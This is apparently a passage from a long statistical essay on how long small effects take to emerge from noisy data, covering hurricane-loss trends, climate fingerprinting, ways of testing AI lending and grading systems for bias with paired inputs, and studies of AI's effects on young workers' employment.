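Hurricane damage is much noisier than temperature, because most of it comes from a few intense storms that happen to hit land. *Signals of Anthropogenic Climate Change in Disaster Data* (Pielke, 2011) describes a study by Pielke, Ryan Crompton and John McAneney of how long climate change would take to show up in US hurricane losses. The study starts from a 2010 projection by Bender and colleagues that the strongest Atlantic hurricanes will become much more common. Pielke later wrote in The Honest Broker that the average of 18 climate models implied 81% more of these storms by 2100 and about 30% more damage.

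Crompton, Pielke and McAneney assumed that the projection was correct. They simulated future losses by combining 106 years of losses, adjusted for inflation, population and wealth, with the projected changes in storms. For the 18-model average, the signal took 260 years to emerge, by which time damage would have risen by 106%. Projections from individual models gave between 120 and 550 years.

The model with the longest time of emergence projected a 9% fall in damage. The scaling rule for trends predicts nearly the same time, about 580 years, because a trend 9/30 as steep as the 18-model average should take (30/9)^(2/3), or 2.2, times as long to emerge.

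The study counted a signal as emerged when fewer than 5% of the simulated records had a trend in the wrong direction. This again corresponds to a power of about 50%, here for a one-sided test. If the errors are roughly normal, a two-sided test would take about 370 years, instead of 260, to reach 80% power.

An S/N threshold would give an even later emergence date. If damage rises linearly and years are independent, a 106% increase that takes 260 years to emerge implies yearly noise of about three times average annual damage. S/N would be only about 0.35 at emergence and would reach 1 only after about 740 years. Average damage could therefore double and still be well within the normal range of single years.

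Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, criticised the study for assuming that storms reaching land would change in the same proportion as all Atlantic storms, which ignores possible changes in storm tracks. Emanuel also criticised its use of five storm categories, which misses changes in intensity within a category, including the highest, which has no upper limit.

Emanuel instead simulated individual storms under four climate models and calculated the wind damage to insured property. For each model, he built 1,000 possible 100-year loss records, with the climate changing steadily from late twentieth-century to late twenty-first-century conditions. Under the same 5% rule, the signal emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years in three models. In the fourth, damage fell slightly, and the signal did not emerge within 200 years. Emergence times beyond 100 years rely on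 extending each record's trend. Assuming that a given wind speed causes much more damage did not change the 113-year result.

Pielke regards these results as confirmation, since only one model gave a time below 100 years. Emanuel describes his times as somewhat shorter and draws a different conclusion for policy. Across his simulations, the distribution of total damage in a warming climate differed appreciably from that in a stable climate after as little as 25 years. He argues that people planning for hurricane damage over decades should account for this shift without waiting for a significant trend. An observer could not see the shift directly, because the real world provides only one of the 1,000 records, so anyone who acts on it has to trust the climate models.

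Emanuel's study and the one he criticised also leave multi-decade natural swings out of the noise. Emanuel argues that researchers can in principle measure such swings and allow for them. If they cannot, emergence would take longer.

The estimates depend heavily on how much storms will change, which is disputed. The Honest Broker quotes the IPCC's 2021 assessment, whose median projection for 2°C of warming shows almost no change in the global number of the strongest storms, though that figure is not specific to the Atlantic. Changes should also show up earlier in the storms than in the losses. Bender and colleagues estimated that the increase in the strongest hurricanes would take 60 years or more to emerge in storm records. Tom Knutson, one of Bender's co-authors, commented that damage "is not the first place to go to look for it".

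The choice of damage measure may matter as much as the projection. A later study by Grinsted and colleagues expressed damage since 1900 as an equivalent area of total destruction instead of in present-day dollars. This raised S/N, and they found an upward trend, which they attribute to more extreme storms caused by global warming. They also found the trend in the older dollar records when they counted only the most damaging events. If they are right, a signal that Crompton, Pielke and McAneney did not expect to emerge for more than a century was already present in the data.

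## Ways to detect a small effect sooner

An observer with only a single national data series has to wait for more years of data. An observer who also knows which other outcomes the effect should change, or which groups it should not affect, can often detect it much sooner. Someone with access to the AI system itself may not need national data at all.

### Combining several outcomes

A fingerprint is a predicted pattern across several outcomes that distinguishes one cause from ordinary variation. Let g be the list of changes that the effect should produce, one for each outcome. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of how much each outcome varies and how closely each pair moves together. An observer can combine the outcomes into one index by giving each a weight. If w is the list of weights, the effect changes the index by wᵀg, and the noise gives the index a variance of wᵀΣw.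 The signal-to-noise ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹g, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. Its square is then

S/N² = gᵀΣ⁻¹g

For two outcomes with separate ratios s₁ and s₂ and a noise correlation of ρ, this becomes

S/N² = (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two outcomes each have an S/N of 0.5 and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. If the effect moves both outcomes the same way, the best index is their sum, and the combined S/N is only 0.53. The second outcome adds little because the noise also moves the two together. If the effect moves them in opposite directions, the best index is their difference. Most of the noise then cancels while the two changes add up. This raises the combined S/N to 1.58.

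| How the effect moves the second outcome | Combined S/N, uncorrelated noise | Combined S/N, noise correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| In the same direction as the first | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| In the opposite direction | 0.71 | 1.58 |

When noise is correlated across outcomes, a second outcome that the effect does not change is more useful than one that it moves in the same direction as the first. The observer can use the unaffected outcome to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it.

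In the lending example, a rise in interest rates might lower approval rates for salaried and self-employed applicants alike, which would look much like the effect of an AI system that was slightly stricter with everyone. A system that was stricter with the self-employed and more lenient with salaried applicants could leave the national approval rate unchanged, but it would widen the gap between the two groups, which interest rates hardly affect. Raising S/N from 0.5 to 1.58 cuts the time needed to detect a step by a factor of ten and a ramp by a factor of about 2.2.

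Climate scientists call the method optimal fingerprinting. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) describes how researchers estimate a scaling factor, the number by which they must multiply the pattern from climate models to match the observations. If the factor differs significantly from zero, they have detected the pattern. If its confidence interval also includes one, the observed change is about the size the models predict, which supports attributing it to the modeled cause.

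The weights are optimal only if the researcher knows Σ. Climate scientists have to estimate it from a limited number of simulations without human influence. A typical pattern contains about 1,000 values for different places and times, often more than the number of simulations, and the estimated matrix may then have no inverse. Researchers have methods for handling this, but Li and Li note that the usual confidence intervals still tend to be too narrow. In the two-outcome example, if the true noise correlation is 0.5 but the observer believes it is 0.8, a test for opposite movements gives a false alarm more than 20% of the time instead of 5%.

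Social statistics have no equivalent of these simulations. A few decades of yearly data are enough to estimate the correlations among a handful of outcomes at most. The observer also has to choose the pattern before looking at the data, because a search through many outcomes will usually find some combination that seems to have changed.

### Two thought experiments with modern instruments

In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) asked how early scientists could have detected human influence on the atmosphere with today's instruments. Assuming accurate temperature measurements from 1860, they found that scientists could have identified human-caused cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere, roughly 25 to 50 kilometres up, by about 1885. With measurements only from the northern mid-latitudes, the date would have been 1894.

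Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere, the layer nearest the ground, and cools the stratosphere above it. *New Developments in "Fingerprint" Studies with Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes a two-step method. Researchers first score each year's temperature map by how closely it resembles the human fingerprint, then compare the trend in these scores with trends of the same length in long simulations of a world without human influence.

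Between 1860 and 1899, carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million, compared with about 54 from 2000 to 2024. The smaller rise was enough to produce a detectable signal in the stratosphere because the cooling there was large and its pattern looked unlike natural variation. The warming of the troposphere would not have emerged until the second half of the twentieth century, partly because natural patterns there look more like the human one. According to the news service ENN, an earlier paper, *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023), found that data from the middle and upper stratosphere make the human fingerprint five times more detectable.

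The 1885 date depends on nine climate models and on assumptions the researchers describe in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. Besides the imaginary instruments, they assumed that the models used accurate histories of greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanoes and the sun, and that the models' responses and natural variability were realistic. They checked the last assumption against observations and found no errors large enough to change the result.

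The historian of science Fleming (2025), in *Counterfactual history*, dismissed the exercise as "merely entertaining", because nineteenth-century scientists had neither the measurements nor the understanding of radiant heat. This is a fair objection to any claim about what people could really have known, but it does not affect the comparison between the two layers of the atmosphere. It also points to an assumption that matters for AI, which is that the imaginary observer of 1885 already knows to look for a pattern that climate scientists did not predict until 1967.

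Measuring in a slightly different place can reverse the conclusion. A US Department of Energy report argued in July 2025 that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, which would contradict the fingerprint. Santer replied that only the lower stratosphere, at 15 to 20 kilometres, had warmed, and that satellites show no such warming higher up.

The second study, *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026), found that if satellite-quality measurements had existed from 1950, human-caused ozone loss would have been identifiable in the tropical upper stratosphere by 1957. Scientists did not report the Antarctic ozone hole until 1985. The main cause of the early loss was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, rather than the gases in spray cans and refrigerators.

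Guan and colleagues used 16 runs of one atmospheric model that differed only in their natural variability. For each place, they divided the average trend since 1950 by the standard deviation of the trend across runs, and looked for the first year when this ratio passed 1.96 and stayed above it. Ozone loss was greater at higher latitudes, but the loss became detectable first in the tropical upper stratosphere because ozone varies very little there.

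The loss would not have been detectable in the total amount of ozone above a place, which policymakers have traditionally followed. At every latitude, the natural variability of that total in the 1950s was at least twice the loss, partly because changes at different heights can mask one another.

The 1957 date is somewhat optimistic. A ratio of 1.96 again means that only about half of all possible histories would show a significant trend. At a constant rate of loss, 80% power would take about two more years. The date also depends on removing the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle. If that effect were left in, the date would be 1963. Guan and colleagues estimated the effect from the years 1950 to 1990, but an observer in 1957 would have had less than one full cycle from which to estimate it.

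### Removing noise that other data can predict

Removing the solar cycle is an example of adjusting for a covariate, a separate measurement that helps to predict the outcome. If covariates predict a share R² of the noise variance, subtracting their prediction leaves

σ² × (1 − R²)

The number of independent cases a study needs falls in the same proportion. If R² is 0.75, a study needs a quarter of the data for the same MDE, or has half the MDE with the same data. The years needed to detect a step also fall to a quarter, but those for a ramp fall only to 63%, because the detection time of a ramp depends less on the noise.

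The covariate has to be something the AI system does not affect. In the lending example, interest rates probably meet this condition. Applicants' average debt may not, since people with large debts could stop applying once they learn that the system rejects them. Adjusting for debt would then remove part of the effect the observer is trying to measure.

The relationship between the covariate and the outcome also has to be known, or stable enough to estimate. With only twenty yearly values, an analyst who tries enough covariates will find some that fit the past well by chance but do not predict later values. Data from before AI came into use help to estimate the relationship, provided that it has not changed since.

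A covariate that rises along with AI use creates a further difficulty, because their effects are hard to separate. If the correlation between the covariate and AI use is r, adjusting for the covariate multiplies the variance of the estimated AI effect by 1/(1−r²), which is about 5.3 when r is 0.9. Even if the covariate halved the residual variance, the variance of the estimate would still be about 2.6 times larger than without the adjustment. Leaving the covariate out would not solve the problem, because the estimated AI effect would then include some of the covariate's effect.

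### Comparing people who are exposed with people who are not

Lenders that have not adopted the AI system face the same interest rates as those that have. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's therefore removes much of the common shocks. If both series have noise variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference is

2σ² × (1 − ρ)

This variance is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.9, it is one-fifth of σ², so detecting a step takes one-fifth as many years. If ρ is 0.3, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes, although the comparison may still help avoid mistaking a national trend for an effect of AI.

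Difference-in-differences, which economists use to look for AI's effects on employment, relies on this subtraction. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. This is often doubtful, because lenders that adopt early may be larger or growing faster. The method also assumes that the AI system doesn't indirectly affect the comparison group. If applicants rejected by the AI system reapply to other lenders, those lenders receive weaker applications and their approval rates fall too. The difference between the groups then understates the AI system's effect.

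Exposure is usually partial, which dilutes the effect just as partial use of a treatment does. Comparing lenders where AI decides 60% of applications with lenders where it decides 40% takes 25 times as much data as comparing full use with none.

When lenders adopt at different dates, each can serve as a comparison until it adopts. This staggered adoption gives better evidence than a single start date, because a recession in one year cannot explain changes that follow adoption in several different years. The observer needs a record of when each lender adopted. The timing also has to be unrelated to where each lender's approval rate was heading, which is most credible if the order was random.

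Analysts should not use lenders that adopted earlier as a comparison for later adopters while the effect is still growing. Suppose each lender's approval rate falls by 0.02 points a year after adoption, and one lender adopts five years before another. In the five years after the second lender adopts, both rates fall by 0.1 points. The difference between them does not change, so the estimated effect is zero.

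### Withholding the system from randomly chosen cases

An institution can avoid most of these problems by continually sending a small random share of its cases to a person instead of the AI system. The two groups then differ only by chance and in who decides their cases. By the formula for randomised comparisons, detecting a fall of 0.1 percentage points in a 91% approval rate takes about 7.1 million applications if people decide 10% of them, and about 65 million if they decide 1%.

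Random withholding needs the institution's cooperation and people who can still do the work without the system. If the AI system makes better decisions, the people in the withheld group lose that benefit. The comparison also measures only the effect on individual decisions. If applicants everywhere start writing their applications to suit the system, both groups change together and the difference between them won't show that change.

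Once nearly everyone uses the same systems, there are no unexposed groups or later adopters left for comparison. If lenders differ only in whether AI decides 95% or 85% of applications, comparing them takes 100 times as much data as comparing lenders that use AI for every application with lenders that use it for none. An observer may have to rely on the single national series and any covariates AI has not yet affected.

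Random withholding is still possible after adoption is complete, but it may no longer measure the same thing. Loan officers who have worked beside the system for years may have adopted its habits, and a lender may no longer employ enough loan officers for the comparison. Comparing one AI system with another would reveal only their differences, not any bias they share. Kohli found a large overlap between different models' errors, so shared biases are a realistic concern. The best time to set up a comparison group is therefore before adoption is complete, even if nobody yet has a reason to suspect a problem.

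### Testing the AI system with paired inputs

A tester with access to the AI system can run a much more sensitive test by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name. A pair scores +1 if the system approves only the first version, −1 if only the second, and 0 if both get the same decision. The average score estimates δ, the effect of that detail on the approval rate.

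Let d be the share of pairs whose decisions differ. A pair's squared score is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the scores is d − δ², which is very close to d when δ is small. With n pairs, the standard error is √(d/n). Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power:

n = 7.84 × d/δ²

Pairing helps because everything else about the application stays the same. If a system approves half of all applications and the two decisions differ in 5% of pairs, a paired test needs a tenth as many decisions as a comparison of two separate groups. The advantage would disappear if the two decisions in a pair were as unrelated as decisions on different applicants.

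To detect an effect (δ) of a tenth of a percentage point when the decision changes in 2% of pairs (d), a tester needs about 157,000 pairs. If every changed decision goes the same way, d equals δ, and about 7,800 pairs are enough. In the national series, a sudden shift of that size would take 784 years to detect.

Some pairs get different decisions only because the model's answers vary from run to run. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, sent an openly available model the same request three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, and got two different decisions. This variation raises d, and a tester can measure it by submitting pairs of identical requests.

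Morla and colleagues also describe how they first misjudged this noise. They gave models job, loan and medical cases in sets of six that differed only in the name, which suggested a race and gender. An earlier draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two identical runs, and took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random draws is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two, so they would expect a similar ratio even if names had no effect. After correcting the method, they found a small but consistent effect of names in four of 34 tests, all four in hiring.

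In the same experiments, differences between the applicants' profiles accounted for 77% to 100% of the variance in scores. Matching removes all of this variance, much as a covariate with a very high R² would. The share is so high partly because the researchers deliberately chose very different profiles.

### What two studies needed to find biases

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated the search for details to vary. A language model read 30 sample applications and proposed details that might influence decisions. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without. The researchers tested seven models released in 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. To find biases that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning, they dropped any detail that a model cited in more than 30% of the cases where its decision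 changed.

The 52 reported biases ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, and each came from a test with 766 to 2,500 pairs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for loan applications was 6.0 points higher when the application described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 points higher when the application used formal language.

Between 5% and 20% of pairs differed. Assuming 20%, the paper gives an MDE of 3.1 points for 1,600 pairs at the usual 5% significance level, which matches the formula above. Testing many details requires a stricter level to limit false alarms. At 0.1%, which allows for about 50 tests, the MDE is 4.6 points. Testing 50 details instead of one therefore takes only about 2.2 times as many pairs per detail to keep the same MDE. If 5% of pairs differed, both MDEs would be half as large, which helps to explain how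 the study could find biases below 2 points.

Only 35 of the 52 reported confidence intervals exclude zero, even though the results had all passed a strict test. The intervals are too wide because the researchers calculated them with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing. For Claude Sonnet 4's 6.0-point bias, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but the P value from the paired test implies a range of roughly 4.4 to 7.6, half as wide. The evidence for these biases is therefore stronger than the intervals suggest.

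Arcuschin and colleagues also say that readers should treat their effect sizes as lower bounds, because the strict tests suppress borderline findings. That suppression makes the number of biases found a lower bound, but not their sizes. When results are selected for significance, the estimates near the threshold are likely to be too large.

The second study, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), compared openly available models' scores for student essays with the scores human raters had already given. The two scores for each essay form a pair, and the variance of the difference between them replaces d in the formula. The researchers added essays five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero.

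Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores were about one point lower than human scores on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to detect this bias. When the prompt contained the full grading rubric, the model's scores for overall quality on a six-point scale had an average bias of only 0.05 points, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the dataset and 1,460 in another. With a short prompt, the bias was 0.39 points and 20 essays were enough. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that a bias eight times as large needs about one-sixtieth as many essays.

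These numbers are not sample sizes for 80% power, so a planner should allow for more essays. The researchers stopped at the first interval that excluded zero, which can happen by luck, and intervals calculated from five essays are usually too narrow. The comparison also measures disagreement with human raters, who may themselves be too lenient about grammar. Kucia and colleagues suggest using small sets of human-scored essays to estimate such differences and correct for them.

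### What paired tests can miss

A paired test can find only the biases that someone thinks to test. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any detail the language model does not propose. When they ran the loan test five times on one model, they found a preference for applicants with good English in four runs, so a single run could have missed it.

Changing details of an application would not reveal the bias in the lending example, because that system is slightly stricter with everyone and would treat both versions the same way. The tester has to compare the AI system's decisions with those of loan officers on the same applications, as in the essay study. If the two disagree on 10% of applications, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 784,000 applications. Asking loan officers for that many new decisions would be expensive, but a lender could run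 the system on applications its staff had already decided, if it had kept all the information they saw and the system had not been trained on the results.

The test also has to resemble actual use. In the essay study, the same model's bias was 0.39 points with one prompt wording and 0.05 with another. Morla and colleagues cite research in which instructions to avoid bias worked in simplified hiring tests but stopped working when the researchers added realistic detail. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring biases of 3 to 5 points using the same résumés that had produced biases of 6 to 12 points in an earlier study. They suggest that asking the models to reason before deciding explains the difference.

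Even an accurate test measures only what the system does with an application. The effect on the national approval rate also depends on how many lenders use the system, how often staff overrule it, and whether rejected applicants find a loan elsewhere. Paired tests can still help with the national data, because they can show which applicants the system treats differently. Before looking at the approval rates, an observer could choose that pattern as the fingerprint to search for.

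## Attempts to find AI effects in population data

Employment is the best-documented case. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have compared workers in occupations that AI can affect with workers in occupations that it mostly cannot. Some report large effects and others report none. They disagree partly because their studies differed in how small an effect they could detect, and partly because they looked at different outcomes, workers and employers.

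### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, looked for a rise in unemployment. It measured each occupation's exposure, roughly the share of working time spent on tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Anthropic's model, Claude, for at work. Uses that assist a person count half as much as uses that automate a task. Computer programmers have an exposure of 75%, while cooks, bartenders and lifeguards have none. The study used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of about 60,000 households, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure.

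Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is not significant. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate from their confidence interval that a difference of about 1 percentage point would be detectable, which they call a ballpark figure. This is probably the distance from the estimate to the end of the interval, or 1.96 standard errors. If so, the standard error is about 0.5 points, a true difference of 1 point would be significant only half the time, and the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.4 points.

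Unemployment in the exposed group is about 3%, so 1.4 points would be a rise of almost half. A quarter of the US labour force is roughly 42 million people, so even a 1-point rise would put more than 400,000 of them out of work. The study had little chance of detecting a rise of a few tenths of a point, but it would almost certainly have detected a doubling of the group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, which Massenkoff and McCrory call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers".

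The study uses difference-in-differences, which cancels any rise in unemployment shared by exposed and unexposed workers. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute such a rise to AI, because AI still leaves many tasks unaffected. If cooks lose their jobs as fast as programmers do, a recession is a more likely cause. This rule is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but it also hides any effect of AI that spreads from one group to the other. Suppose AI puts 1% of exposed workers out of work, and some of them take bartending jobs that other people would have had. If unemployment among unexposed workers then rises by 0.6 points, the measured gap is 0.4 points, which the study would detect about 13% of the time.

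The two groups also differ in ways besides their exposure to AI. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often work in person. A shock unrelated to AI can therefore change the unemployment gap between the groups by far more than the effect the study was designed to detect.

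Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear effect when they defined the exposed group differently, from the most exposed half of workers to the top 5%, or when they used unemployment insurance claims instead of survey answers.

Unemployment figures can also miss people who never get a first job. The survey records an unemployed person's previous occupation, which new entrants don't have, and some new entrants stop looking and leave the labour force. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2% a month for unexposed occupations, but for the most exposed occupations it averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

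The 14% fall in hiring is only just significant, so its standard error is about 7% and the 95% interval runs from almost no fall to about 28%. The minimum detectable effect is about 20%. If the true fall were 7%, the estimate would be significant about 17% of the time, and significant estimates would average about two and a half times the true fall. The result is therefore better evidence that hiring fell than of how much it fell. Massenkoff and McCrory add that the people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school, and that surveys often record job changes wrongly.

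### Payroll records of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a larger effect in a much larger dataset, the monthly records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

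In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replace the 16% headline figure with a different measure. They report that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. The same measure stood at 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap widened by 4 points in eleven months. Comparing the old 16% with the new 19% would understate this change.

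They changed the headline measure because the new one needs no modelling choices and the old one changed substantially when they revised the data. The revision improved the matching of occupations to exposure scores and filled in occupation codes missing from about 30% of the records. The first version, from August 2025, reported a within-firm decline of 11.7 log points for the most exposed fifth (close to 11.7% for changes this small), with a P value of 0.02. Applying the same rules to the revised data gives a decline of 5.3 log points, with a P value of 0.26.

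That does not refute the earlier result. A P value of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 4.7 log points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 15 log points to a rise of about 4, and includes the old estimate. But the first estimate had a standard error of about 5, so it had to be at least 10 log points to be significant, whatever the true decline was. A later estimate was therefore likely to be somewhat smaller even without the corrections to the data. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth changed little (from 10.5 to 12.8 log points) and is still significant.

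The revision's main regression compares 608 occupations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6. The MDE is therefore about 10 points, well below the observed gap.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education by comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halves to 9.1 points. The standard error rises to 5.3, which raises the MDE to 15 points, so a true gap of 9 points would be missed more than half the time. In a second sample, which follows firms since 2021 instead of 2018, the same control reduces the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points and makes the variance of the estimate about five times larger. Education and exposure are closely correlated, with no occupation in the least exposed fifth having more than 35% college graduates, so their effects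 are hard to separate in these data.

Whether to control for education depends on why it is related to employment. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills, or employers wanted fewer graduates for some other reason unrelated to AI, leaving education out would count those effects as effects of AI. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so education may be part of the way AI affects jobs, and controlling for it would then remove some of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

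The standard error of 3.6 points also doesn't account for shocks that hit most office jobs at once, as the pandemic did, because it treats occupations as independent. By mid-2020 the relative position of young workers in exposed occupations had risen about 13 points above its level in 2018 and 2019, and by November 2022 it had lost that gain. Since the gap can rise and fall by 13 points within a few years without generative AI, a fall of 17 or 18 points is less remarkable than five standard errors would suggest.

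Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if the fall were only the end of the pandemic boom, it should have stopped when the gap returned to its old level, but it continued for more than three years, long after interest rates had peaked. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates changes the estimate by only 0.1 points, and leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference.

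Their best evidence that AI played a role is the pattern of the decline. They sorted occupations by whether people use Claude mainly to automate the work or to assist with it. An increase of one standard deviation in automating use goes with a fall of about 10 points in young workers' employment (standard error 1.8). Assisting use shows no such relationship. The link with automation weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. A general slump in office jobs would not obviously produce this pattern. Even so, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, says that the data alone cannot show how much of the gap AI caused.

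The absence of a measured gap among older workers is weak evidence that there is none. For workers aged 35 to 40, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed occupations is 0.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true difference could be 6 points in either direction. The study would have about a 10% chance of detecting a 2-point gap in any one of the older age groups. Because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, a 2-point gap among everyone else would involve roughly as many jobs as the 18-point gap among the young.

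### Why the studies disagree

The table gives the MDE of each comparison, in some cases with a standard error inferred from a P value or a confidence interval.

| Comparison of more and less exposed occupations | Estimate | MDE |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all ages, household survey | Slight rise, not significant | About 1.4 points |
| New jobs, ages 22–25, household survey | −14% | About 20% |
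| Employment, ages 22–25, payroll data | −17.9 points | 10 points |
| The same, controlling for education | −9.1 points | 15 points |
| The same, within firms, with the 2025 rules | −5.3 log points | 13 log points |
| Employment, ages 35–40, payroll data | +0.1 points | 9 points |
| Employment, ages 22–25, American Community Survey, 2022–24 | −2.2 points | 5 points |

The monthly household survey's **sample size** is too small to confirm or refute the payroll result for particular occupations. The survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month. With about 35 independent respondents, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of 17% and the month-to-month change a standard deviation of 24%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do find monthly swings of 20% or more. Detecting a 16% fall in the number of young developers would take about 500 independent respondents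 before the fall and 500 after it. Reaching those numbers would take about 15 months of interviews on each side, and longer in practice because the survey interviews the same households several times.

Sample size cannot explain the result in the last row of the table, which comes from the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey with results up to 2024. It shows a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point gap in the opposite direction. The payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points over the same two years. A national gap of that size would be nearly eight standard errors from zero in the survey, so sampling error would not have hidden it.

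The difference must therefore come from who the data cover or how the survey counts them. Compared with the economy as a whole, ADP's clients include a larger share of large firms and manufacturers, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps are similar, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey, although the survey's interval runs from 7 to 35. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers' employment grew 24.5 points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed according to the survey, but 7.4 points more slowly according to the payroll data.

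Part of this difference may be an artefact of the survey's weighting. The Census Bureau changed the population weights in 2024 after revising its estimates of migration, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Without weights, the survey's gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points, but most of the difference remains unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy. They suggest, for example, that young people who would once have joined ADP's clients may now work for firms outside the sample.

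**The choice of outcome** can also affect whether a study detects an effect. According to the payroll study, the decline came from reduced hiring, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. A firm that hires fewer graduates does not put any of its own staff out of work by doing so. Massenkoff and McCrory found a flat unemployment rate and a 14% fall in job finding, which are both consistent with this.

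Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, tracked new graduates by field of study. It found that for the most exposed fields, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. The two results do not conflict, because pay within each job can stay the same while fewer people get the better-paid jobs.

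Whether a study finds an effect depends most on the ages of the workers it covers, because averaging over all workers dilutes an effect on the young. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks changes in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found broad stability over 33 months of data. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI came into wide use. It also found no relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The latest update, from 14 October 2026, again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according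 to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yale's result is compatible with a large effect on young workers. In November 2022, about 57% of the young workers in the payroll data were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall in those occupations is about 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. Young workers make up less than a tenth of all workers, so the shortfall is at most about one job in a hundred overall. Even if the payroll result held for the whole country, the national mix of occupations would have shifted by only about a percentage point in three and a half years. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, likewise says that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that aggregate data do not easily show.

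Recent payroll figures for all ages are similarly muted. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

**Method** explains much of the remaining difference between estimates. With the same payroll data and the same age group, the estimated decline ranges from about 5% to 19%, depending on whether the analyst compares workers within firms, controls for education or divides one growth rate by another. These approaches measure different things, so more records would not settle which estimate is right. The evidence that hiring of young people fell in exposed occupations is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused most of the fall is weaker. None of these studies could have detected an effect of one or two percent on overall employment.

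### Have chatbots changed human forecasts?

Employment effects are large enough for economists to debate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines whether the errors of language models have spread to people who may consult them, which is closer to the small biases in the lending example. The data come from Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

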